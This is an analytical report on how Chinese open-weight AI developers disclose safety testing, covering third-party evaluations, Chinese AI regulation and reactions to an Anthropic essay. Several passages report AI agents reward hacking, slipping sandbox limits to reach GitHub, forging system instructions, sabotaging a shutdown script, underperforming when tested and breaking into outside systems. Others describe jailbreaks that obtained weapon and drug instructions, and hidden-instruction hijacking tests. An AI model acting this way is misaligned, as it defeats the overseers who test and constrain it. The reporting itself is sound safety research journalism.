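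The panel did find that Z.ai, like xAI, had shared more about how it assesses risk than it had for the previous edition. Z.ai also said it was developing a plan for existential risk. The panel praised several practices that Chinese law requires, such as labelling AI-generated content and reporting incidents. It thought that, in some areas, Chinese rules and standards gave companies a firmer basis for accountability than Western companies had. Even the better Western disclosures left out important risks and relied on outside reviewers who were not really independent.

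An index like this is an almost purely reputational sanction, since a D harms only a company's standing. The companies did not seem alarmed. When Reuters asked for comment, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not immediately reply, and xAI sent what looked like an automatic message, "Legacy media lies". Silence towards a reporter is weak evidence that a company is unconcerned, but an apology like 01.AI's would have been easy to notice.

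Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index, from the same month, measures only what companies disclose. A company gets a point for each question it answers publicly and adequately. DeepSeek got four points on the first fifteen questions, which are about training data.

DeepSeek earned two of them for explaining which models generated its artificial training data and why, which the assessors wrote that the *Nature* paper helped clarify. It earned the other two for describing how and why it filters data. The filters remove hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringement. DeepSeek got nothing for disclosing its largest public datasets, what it pays for licensed data, or how it treats the people who produce data by hand.

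One of the zeros is also a small test of public pressure. Website owners can more easily block a company's crawler, the program that collects pages for training, if they know its name. Somebody asked DeepSeek for the name in a public request on GitHub, and the assessors found no reply, although the answer would have been one word. Developers therefore don't answer every easy request, and they seem to find a polite question easier to ignore than an accusation of copying.

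These scores are only loosely related to safety. Whether a company names the datasets it used does not determine whether its model will help someone make a weapon.

### Outsiders test GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the safety nonprofit SaferAI soon evaluated it. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks. The model did not refuse any of the offensive cyber tasks or the biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses.

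*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a more mixed picture. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American government's standards agency. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, ran the model on its own servers and tried to misuse it in several ways.

| Test | Design | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Openly malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests, alone and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks | Refused most, even with a jailbreak |
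| Long tasks in developing exploits | 10 tasks of up to 300 turns each | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | A private set of questions, with and without jailbreaks | Answered less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones |
| Hijacking an agent | 31 public attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents | Never hijacked |

GLM-5.2 has safeguards, but they respond more to how a request is worded than to what the work could do. The model refused plainly criminal requests but helped with the same kind of work when it looked like an ordinary technical task. This may be why SaferAI recorded no refusals on its tasks, while CAISI recorded many.

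Hijacking is a different danger, in which an agent that reads its user's email may obey instructions a stranger has hidden there. GLM-5.2 resisted every public attack of this kind. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. A business directly benefits from this protection because its own files are at stake. The victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon are usually not the developer's customers, so the developer has less commercial reason to prevent those harms.

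CAISI's comparison somewhat favours the American models. CAISI tested them with all the protections their companies provide to the public, including separate filters, whereas GLM-5.2 had only the protections Z.ai had trained into its weights. The comparison is therefore a fairer guide to what each model will do for a user than to how carefully each company trained its model. But the results overstate GLM-5.2's safety in one respect, because CAISI left the trained refusals in place, and anyone who has the weights can remove them.

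CAISI did not look only for faults, although as an American government agency it has an obvious interest in finding them in a Chinese product. It wrote that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and rated it well for resisting hijacking.

CAISI also looked for Z.ai's own results and found that Z.ai had reported none on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards, although it had advertised GLM-5.2's coding scores. Z.ai may well have measured how often the model resists hijacking and chosen not to publish the result. If so, it gave up good publicity, which suggests that it did not expect customers to care.

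In August Z.ai did publish cyber scores for its next model, GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that they included a score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that CAISI had used in July. Z.ai also delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). CAISI's report may have prompted the disclosure, but Z.ai also had more to report because GLM-5.3 was better at hacking than its predecessor.

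### Britain and the United States test Kimi K3

Outsiders usually test an open-weight model after its weights are released. They could test Kimi K3 earlier because Moonshot offered it through its own service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI released the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

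The institutes ran two main tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit in 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the software that runs web pages inside the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score of the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

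| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most serious kind of exploit | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the best closed models did so six or seven times. A model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at most once in ten attempts about 15% of the time, so K3 could be somewhat better than it looked. But the simulated network had no defenders, the institutes gave the model its first foothold, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if somebody directed it and gave it access.

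The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. This finding does not show how K3 would respond to an openly criminal request of the kind GLM-5.2 refused. The institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores in the table compare the models' ability and not their readiness to refuse.

Moonshot nevertheless released the weights, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes. The institutes had not recommended a delay, and their main finding, that K3 was far behind the most dangerous models, could have reassured Moonshot. OpenAI had applied a stricter standard to gpt-oss by asking whether its release would advance what open models could do. Nobody had persuaded Moonshot to adopt that standard, which K3 would have failed on cyberattack because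 it outscored GLM-5.2, until then the most capable open-weight model, on both tests.

There is less reason for reassurance as open-weight models catch up with closed ones on cyber tasks. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. If the gap stays this small, a company that publishes no tests for dangerous capabilities will eventually release a model as capable as those that American companies now restrict.

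### When a published safeguard fails

DeepSeek did publish tests of the safety filter on its own service. In the supplement to its *Nature* paper, it reports that the filter cut R1's unsafe answers under jailbreaks to 4.3%. Staff at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, later tried the model on DeepSeek's website, where the filter should have been working. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that they used an old jailbreak in English and easily got instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. They were as successful with one of Alibaba's Qwen chatbots, whereas OpenAI closed their accounts after a single such prompt.

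A few successful attempts don't give a failure rate or prove that DeepSeek's figure was wrong. These testers may have used a jailbreak that the filter handles badly. But even if the figure is accurate on average, someone who has found one reliable jailbreak can still get past the filter.

### What the papers say about misbehaving agents

Chinese developers are more open about what goes wrong in training. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian think tank ASPI, reviewed their recent technical papers in his newsletter *AI Under Heaven*. All the models had trouble with reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment, for example, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles hitting the same three targets because this earned more points than finishing the race. Alibaba's Qwen team concluded in a June 2026 paper that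 reward hacking is "not a bug that can be patched" and will follow from any long training towards an imperfect goal.

The consequences are more serious with agents that can use a computer. Developers train and test them in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what they can reach. Xiaomi, Z.ai and DeepSeek report that agents used whatever network access the sandbox allowed to look for answers elsewhere, including on GitHub. DeepSeek admits the most, reporting that its model reached GitHub through other channels after the team had denied it access, and that it tried to forge official system instructions. Moonshot reports that Kimi K3 sometimes crashed its systems in early training.

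Other companies leave gaps in what they publish. MiniMax has written frankly about reward hacking in mathematical proofs and chatbots, but neither it nor Moonshot has written about whether its agents try to leave the sandbox. In August 2026, the American start-up Frontier Security put Moonshot's K3 in a badly configured sandbox that let it reach certain websites, and the model went straight to GitHub. Moonshot has probably seen similar behaviour.

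Alibaba has also tested its competitors' models. In late September, its AI group compared the new Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai, and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most likely to try to leave the sandbox to find answers. Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers did not measure whether any of the attempts succeeded. As a rival, Alibaba had good reason to publish a result that embarrassed Z.ai, but it also owns part of Z.ai and reported its own model's attempts. If Chinese companies regularly published such comparisons, they could put more pressure on one another than a foreign index does.

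One company admits that its agents forge instructions but says nothing about whether its model helps people build weapons. This is probably partly because reward hacking like this spoils training. Engineers want to know how others have dealt with it, and a team that describes a clever fix gains respect. Publishing how often a model gives dangerous answers doesn't help other engineers train a better one. The papers are therefore useful evidence, but they cover the failures that interest their authors most.

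None of the papers describes an agent that broke out of a properly secured sandbox or harmed another organisation's systems, and Colville knows of no outside evaluator who has found such a case. This is mildly reassuring, but he sees no guarantee that technical papers will mention such problems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI published its own account, so OpenAI had nothing to gain by staying silent. Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities, but neither Chinese nor American national rules require them to tell the public. Colville thinks the Chinese reporting system makes the public less likely to hear of an incident from either the developer or the victim. He also notes that information about emergencies in China has become scarcer under Xi Jinping.

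Z.ai briefly went further than the papers by keeping a public list of software flaws that GLM-5.3 had found, all of which the company said were already known. It later took the list down and now says on its website that it will publish future findings through the state's vulnerability databases.

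## How do the Chinese state and Chinese scientists affect these norms?

Chinese officials write their own rules for AI developers, and those rules can prevent a developer from doing what foreign critics want. Chinese scientists have also brought foreign concerns about dangerous AI to China, and some of these concerns have appeared in official documents. A Chinese company that starts testing its models more carefully may therefore be responding to a Chinese regulator or scientist, even if the idea first appeared in English.

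### What Chinese law covers

China regulates AI mainly through the services companies offer to the public. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require anyone who runs a public chatbot in mainland China to keep it from producing forbidden content, such as calls to overthrow the government. If the chatbot could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The measures exempt research and development as long as the company doesn't offer the resulting service to the mainland public.

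This helps explain why DeepSeek uses a filter to enforce local policies on its own service but does not release the filter with the weights. The measures do not apply to an American who downloads R1 and runs it at home.

Chinese officials have dealt with dangerous capabilities mainly through guidance. Several Chinese scholars want legal limits on publishing the most capable models, but their proposals had not reached legislation when the Jamestown Foundation reviewed them in August 2026. Developers still largely decided for themselves whether a model contained too much information about pathogens to publish, although they could break the law if their chatbot repeated a banned political claim.

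### Three versions of a safety framework

The most important guidance comes from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework lists AI risks and recommends precautions. The committee published the first version on September 9, 2024, to put Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice, according to *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards.

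A new version has followed each September. *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary in OhmyNews, cites a summary of the changes by Wen Yuheng of China University of Political Science and Law. Version 1.0 covered faults in the technology and dangers in its use. Version 2.0 added principles for trustworthy AI and wider effects, including effects on jobs and ethics. Version 3.0 turned to agents and robots, because an agent's computations can now have physical consequences.

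Version 2.0, from September 2025, matters most for open models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that it shows growing concern about people abusing open-source models and about humans losing control of AI. They call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. Leading companies helped draft Version 2.0, according to Lin (2025) in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*. SESEC notes that it also introduced principles for grading risks. A regulator would need such principles to treat a frontier model differently from a translation app.

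TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, at the opening of a national cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The framework acknowledges that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because the company alone designs the safeguards, outsiders can hardly audit them and users can't adjust them. An official could cite this passage to support either open or closed release.

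The drafters warn that an attacker can now launch a complex cyberattack by describing it in ordinary language, and that defences built on fixed rules and known samples may fail. They also describe agents that attack other systems without malicious instructions, because breaking in helps them finish a legitimate task.

The drafters describe loss of control in terms familiar to Western safety researchers. They say a model may seize permissions and resources it was not given, deceive its testers or hide what it can do. They cite reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did worse when they noticed they were being tested, and broke into real outside systems to improve a score. They name no companies, but the shutdown case resembles an experiment that the American group Palisade Research published in 2025, and the break-in fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in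 July 2026. The preface adds that AI is beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction may escape human control.

Other risks on the list have little to do with Western safety research. TC260 treats foreign export controls as a danger to the AI supply chain, and OhmyNews notes that the framework also covers ideological security and, in an appendix, a right not to be forced to take sides between countries. Another appendix recommends that each AI agent have its own identity and as few permissions as possible, that a human approve risky actions, and that the operator cancel the agent's credentials when it is taken out of service.

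### Tests for the regulator

The framework is guidance, so its effect depends on how officials apply it. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, of a technical centre under the internet regulator, admits in the same article that regular professional testing still has gaps. He mentions poisoned training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of models' guardrails.

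This system could make Chinese models safer without satisfying the disclosure norm. A developer could test its model thoroughly, show the results to a verifier and the regulator, and publish nothing. Foreign researchers would then have to trust officials who care about political content as well as weapons.

Developers have a say in these rules, unlike those of a foreign journal. A January 2026 draft TC260 guideline on the safe use of AI lists Alibaba Cloud, Huawei, Xiaomi and Ant Group among the organisations that wrote it, alongside banks and state laboratories. Companies that helped write a standard can't easily dismiss it as foreign interference or as the work of people who don't understand engineering, but they can also keep its requirements weak.

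### Xi backs both openness and control

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping praised open source, called for AI to remain under control, and promised help for developing countries. Twenty-nine countries signed up as founding members of a new World AI Cooperation Organization based in the city. The Jamestown Foundation compares it to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, except that China mainly contributes access to models instead of loans. Countries can already download many of those models, so Xi's promise would seem empty if Chinese companies stopped publishing them.

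The Chinese government has its own reasons to want model weights published. A ministry, bank or army unit that holds a model's weights can run it offline on secret data, and no provider can cut off its access. A closed Chinese model would keep the data in China, but its owner could withdraw the service. Published weights also let Chinese chip makers adapt their products to popular models. Gu Lingyun, a scholar at Peking University, calls open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty".

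Some Chinese scholars expect Chinese open models to spread Chinese norms. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the standards that come with them. He calls this "using technology to carry rules". The weights alone seem unlikely to spread norms, since a user in Nairobi can fine-tune away a Chinese model's refusals as easily as an American model's. Training courses, technical support and shared standards might have more influence.

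### Proposed standards for open models

The same government also has to decide which models are too dangerous to give away. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual-property court held in May 2026, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

| Technology | Chen's proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Basic and general-purpose | Developers file details with the regulator and publish |
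| Strategic and frontier | Export controls and a security assessment before release |
| Core technology for national security | Closed in principle, or open only within strict limits |

Chen's proposal resembles the restraint norm, except that a regulator makes the judgment instead of the developer. It doesn't define the boundaries between levels, which a developer would need to know before spending months on a model it hoped to publish.

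Huang Li, another scholar, has suggested a more specific test, which would forbid developers to publish any model whose weights could help someone work out how to synthesise parts of a biological or chemical weapon, or could be used to find weaknesses in computer systems. Read literally, the second half would ban almost every good coding model, because a model that can find bugs for a program's owner can also find them for an attacker. The rule would need a threshold, such as a score on a test of working exploits, before anyone could apply it sensibly.

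A senior engineer at Z.ai told the Jamestown Foundation that publishing the largest models changes little. The engineer's reasoning was that few people have the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China, and that the United States, which has the computers, already has stronger models. This argument underrates the threat from criminals, who can rent a hosted copy of Kimi K3 without owning any chips, though the host can close their accounts.

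By late July, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster, CCTV, was explaining tiered controls to a general audience, which suggests that the idea had support beyond the universities. The Ministry of Commerce had meanwhile begun talking to companies about limits on the most advanced models, an early step towards its draft export ban.

### Who hears about an incident

Chinese rules also affect what a developer can say when something goes wrong. Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Law Revision Progresses With Expected Hike In Penalties* summarises the incident-reporting measures that took effect on November 1, 2025. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must report an incident within one hour, central government departments within two, and other network operators within four. Most companies report to the provincial internet regulator, which refers the most serious cases to higher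 authorities. Concealing or falsifying a report can bring heavier penalties if the consequences are serious.

A regulator who learns of an escaped agent within four hours may be able to warn others. But the company doesn't have to tell the public, so foreign critics might not hear of the escape and couldn't criticise the company for it.

Separate rules, in force since September 2021, cover security flaws in software. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Someone who finds a flaw in another company's product generally may not publish it before a fix is available, and may not give unpublished details to any foreign organisation except the product's maker.

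Part of this is ordinary good practice. Western researchers also keep a flaw secret until the maker has fixed it, because a public description would help attackers. The Chinese rules add early notice to the state and restrictions on which foreigners may be told.

### Z.ai's ledger

Z.ai encountered this system in August 2026. When it launched GLM-5.3, it said it had worked with Chinese security teams to search real open-source software for flaws. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that they found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and rated 1,097 as medium or high severity. Some were in operating systems and browser engines, and some were about 40 years old.

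These are Z.ai's own figures, but the company offered a way to check some of them. It set up a public Security Disclosure Ledger to track the flaws and their status, as My Big Plunge reported in *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. At launch, the ledger listed 53 flaws as publicly disclosed, about 2% of the total. The rest were under embargo while Z.ai notified the affected projects.

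Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as an answer to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use, and said that small security teams and open-source programmers should have such tools too. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that the company also promised to audit selected open-source projects. The ledger suited Z.ai's argument because a public record of repaired flaws would have been good evidence that the company meant to help.

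Z.ai later took the ledger down in favour of state vulnerability databases. Colville thinks this shows that even a lab that wants to disclose information needs the government's permission. He cites no order to remove the ledger, so Z.ai may have acted out of caution or on its lawyers' advice. Z.ai had said that the ledger listed only flaws already public, so a clear breach of the 2021 rules is unlikely.

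Still, this is one of the more informative cases for judging how much reputation matters. Foreign programmers had reason to welcome the ledger, Z.ai had reason to want their approval, and keeping a web page online costs little. If Chinese rules or officials prompted the removal, they outweighed these reasons to keep it up. Z.ai can still contact the maintainers of affected projects directly, but everyone else has lost a convenient way to check the company's claims.

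### Limits on travel

The state may also be keeping some developers away from people who might influence them. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. In March The Information reported that High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent, was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general ban on foreign travel.

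If the reports are accurate, the limits fall on the engineers who decide what to test. They can still read foreign papers and argue on GitHub, but they would miss the private conversations in which people admit which tests failed and how much a safety report cost them. Chinese academics who work on AI safety seem to have had more freedom, since a group of them launched an organisation in Paris in February 2025.

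### Scientists carry the argument home

Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, trace the institute to a few Chinese scientists who began to worry about advanced AI in the late 2010s. Their concerns gained standing in China in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures publicly joined foreign ones in addressing AI risk. In May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University and the Beijing scientist Zeng Yi signed it. That November, Chinese officials and scientists attended the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

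Scientists then began to agree on details. In March 2024 a group that included the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, met in Beijing and set out red lines: no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks by itself or mislead its makers about any of this. Self-improvement, autonomous cyberattack and deception all appear as risks in TC260's version 3.0, two and a half years later. It is plausible that these norms reached the drafters through the scientists, though the overlap doesn't prove it.

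After Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes, some of the same Chinese experts wanted a counterpart and launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris summit in February 2025. Its leading figures include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Its address and phone number are at Tsinghua. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety", the reverse of the English order.

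CnAISDA brings together existing bodies without replacing them. Its members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the ministry think tank behind the 2024 commitments. Another member, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has done little work on AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to promote industrial growth. This structure let the government avoid choosing one institution over the others.

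The association mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. By mid-2025 it had shown few signs of testing Chinese frontier models itself, as the British institute does, although some of its members run tests. Singer and colleagues think its founders are sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government probably supports it largely to have a place in international discussions. These limits make it easier for the association to introduce an idea to officials than to make DeepSeek publish a safety report.

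### A warning for Party officials

On September 30, 2026, Zeng Yi made the argument in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper meant to educate officials at every level. Zeng now directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works under the city government, and sits on a United Nations advisory body. According to Colville, he argued that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligent AI until scientists have confirmed that people can control it, warned of a disaster comparable to Chernobyl, and called for international red lines.

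Zeng pointed to the trouble OpenAI and Anthropic had with their own agents. This probably persuaded his readers more than a foreign petition would have, because he could present caution as a lesson from American mistakes. Acharya's "insider proponents" work in much the same way.

The argument also conflicts with what some Chinese developers want. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, has named superintelligence and AI that improves itself as the company's goals. If officials adopted Zeng's condition, Z.ai would have to satisfy them before pursuing either goal. An article in a Party newspaper shows that editors find the subject acceptable, but it isn't an order. Chinese leaders also still want AI to spread quickly. The State Council wants it to reach 70% of China's society and economy within two years, according to Lingua Sinica.

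### Fangcun tests DeepSeek

Criticism of a particular Chinese model can also come from inside China. Fangcun AI, a Chinese safety company, recently published an independent assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, reports that Fangcun found the model substantially safer than earlier DeepSeek models and that it matched or came close to leading closed models in several areas. Fangcun also found cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over staying within its permitted limits.

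The newspaper gives no scores and doesn't explain how Fangcun ran the tests, including how many tasks there were, which closed models Fangcun used for comparison, or how often the model broke a limit. The finding is credible mainly because DeepSeek's engineers had described similar behaviour in training. The praise is harder to check because DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash had no safety section to compare it with.

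Fangcun was careful in criticising DeepSeek. Li Xiaojian, Fangcun's chief executive, said that the company had not found problems specific to DeepSeek and wanted to draw attention to industry-wide challenges. This made the criticism easier for DeepSeek to accept or ignore. Li also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic work with outside safety organisations.

Fangcun has a commercial interest in testing, because it hopes to develop safety products and Li expects demand for outside testers to grow. That doesn't necessarily make its results wrong, and it might keep the tests going after journalists lose interest, if Chinese customers begin to ask for them. Dong Yinpeng, Fangcun's chief scientist, argued that training alone can't keep an agent within its limits and that companies also need to monitor it while it works. Businesses that install DeepSeek can use that advice regardless of what DeepSeek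 publishes.

### Did China borrow these ideas?

The evidence for foreign influence is strongest on loss of control. Chinese scientists signed a foreign statement, drafted red lines with foreign colleagues, and built a body that they openly compared to the British and American AI safety institutes. Official texts later described models that deceive their testers, a danger that researchers had studied mostly in American models. Both the timing and the wording of these texts are consistent with foreign influence. CAICT's 2024 report on AI risk governance says that it draws widely on international efforts, though it starts from Chinese industry practice.

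China needed no foreign encouragement to control what chatbots say, and it had some safety research before the AI safety summits. In the preface to a January 2026 report, CAICT traces its work to a 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI and a 2022 safety framework. Think tanks tend to cite their own work, but both dates precede the Bletchley summit and the first AI safety institutes.

The security services' priorities are clearer still. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* summarises an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, listed six risks from AI. The first was that hostile forces would use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten China's political system. Others included leaks of secret data and foreign technology monopolies. Putting political security first suggests that Chen did not simply take his priorities from the Western safety literature.

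Chen's second risk suggests that some Chinese safety concerns are a response to what American models can do, rather than borrowed from the West or purely domestic. He named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making cyberattacks much cheaper, and said that this endangered China's critical infrastructure. Any government with such infrastructure to protect might reach the same conclusion without hearing Western criticism. This would explain why cyberattack receives so much attention in version 3.0, and it means that agreement between Chinese and Western documents is often weak evidence of influence.

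Lingua Sinica is more sceptical, arguing that China talks about safety partly to lead the organisations that will write global rules. The State Council's 2017 AI plan listed a stronger international position as the main benefit, ahead of security and growth. Provincial governments have often ignored environmental and safety rules when Beijing wanted growth, and may do the same with AI. This argument can explain why China has produced more declarations than published tests, but it doesn't explain as well why scientists such as Zeng were worried about safety before such concern brought China any diplomatic advantage.

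The Chinese government's wish to lead on AI safety also gives foreigners a way to embarrass it. On September 15, 2026, reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about warnings from American AI researchers. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for stronger safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control" and cited version 3.0 of the framework, which TC260 had published the day before, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The framework took much longer than a day to draft, so those warnings can't have led to it. But it would be more awkward for Beijing if a Chinese developer ignored the framework now that the ministry has cited it to the world's press.

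## Why do some Chinese developers reject Western calls for restraint?

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that the AI industry should slow down. He also asked Washington to keep advanced chips out of China. The best-known Chinese replies were mostly about who would control advanced AI after a slowdown, and whether to believe an American company that stood to gain from one. They contained little about whether advanced AI is dangerous.

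### A DeepSeek engineer says goodbye to his craft

Within two days of Amodei's essay, Liu Shengyu published a long post on his personal WeChat account. Liu is in charge of DeepSeek's kernels, the low-level programs that make a chip run each step of a model's computation quickly. He titled the post 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》, "I have no choice but to bury my talent in yesterday".

Most of it is about his job. Liu wrote the main attention kernel for V4.1 and expected AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months or a year. *DeepSeek算子负责人* (三言财经, 2026) reports that he compared himself to a master knitter after the invention of the knitting machine. The knitter can still outdo rivals who use the same machine, but no longer enjoys the work.

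Liu also explained why he keeps improving a technology that will replace him. He does it partly because he finds it as much fun as a video game, and partly because he thinks stopping would achieve nothing, since other companies' models would still advance and end his career. In Zhang's (2026) translation in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, he writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too".

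Near the end he imagined two futures. In one, which he called communism, AI frees people from want. In the other, which he named after the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, a few technology companies hold most of the resources and only a tiny minority can use the best AI. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) adds that he expected this to make it ever harder for people to rise in society. He wanted the most advanced AI to be open and cheap for everyone, and wrote that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make it so. He especially didn't want Anthropic to control it, and compared that to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. He gave this as a reason for staying at DeepSeek, which publishes its models.

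On the evening of September 15 he added a note saying that the passage about Anthropic was his personal opinion and not his employer's position, according to East Money's *DeepSeek 刘胜与 《我不得不把才华埋葬在昨天》文章引热议* (2026). He also said that he had written the post to say goodbye to the years when he wrote kernels by hand, not to contrast DeepSeek with Anthropic. According to Zhang, DeepSeek has neither endorsed the post nor asked him to remove it.

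NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, citing Nikkei Asia, overstates Liu's position by presenting him as rejecting Amodei's call for a slower pace. Neither the passages Zhang translates nor the long quotations in East Money mention Amodei's essay. On pace, Liu says only that one engineer or one company can't slow the race by dropping out of it, which is an argument against slowing down unilaterally. He might well welcome a slowdown that bound everyone, provided it didn't leave Anthropic in front.

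### How the post went down in China

The post had more than 100,000 readers on WeChat and topped the trending list on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Zhang found sympathetic coverage in the Chinese outlets Huxiu, 36Kr and Yicai, and overwhelmingly supportive comments on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu. Some commenters called Amodei's warnings alarmist, and others called Anthropic "techno-fascist". People who comment on a viral post are not a representative sample of Chinese engineers. But DeepSeek recruits from the same circles, and its managers would notice if talented people there came to see restraint as surrender to Anthropic.

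Some in the Chinese media were uncomfortable with the comparison to Hitler. 三言财经 praised Liu's idealism but referred only to unnamed foreign AI companies and to "extreme forces", rather than Hitler, getting a weapon before the Allies.

Chinese engineers were already suspicious of Amodei. In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a policy writer who belongs to several WeChat groups for leading Chinese AI engineers and investors described how members reacted to some of Amodei's earlier comments on DeepSeek. Many thought he was not entirely wrong but had left out inconvenient facts and was being small-minded. One engineer complained that Amodei, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg and Alexandr Wang were all calling for restrictions on China's AI industry.

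Zhang sees this as a change of mood. Chinese technologists grew up in an international profession and believed until recently that they and their American colleagues wanted much the same things. She thinks they are becoming more radical because they are now concluding that Americans are driven by hostility to China. The Chinese boycott of NeurIPS that spring fits her account.

### What Beijing objected to

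Chinese officials had plenty to quote from Amodei's essay. According to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026), Amodei wanted Washington to block sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centres abroad. He also warned of "grave danger" to the United States and everyone else if China took the lead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

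The Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied on September 14 that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook "packed with containment provisions targeting China". As quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily, another state newspaper, objected that a "global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". It also accused Amodei, along with Altman and Elon Musk, who had both backed him, of trying to blunt China's advance, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic.

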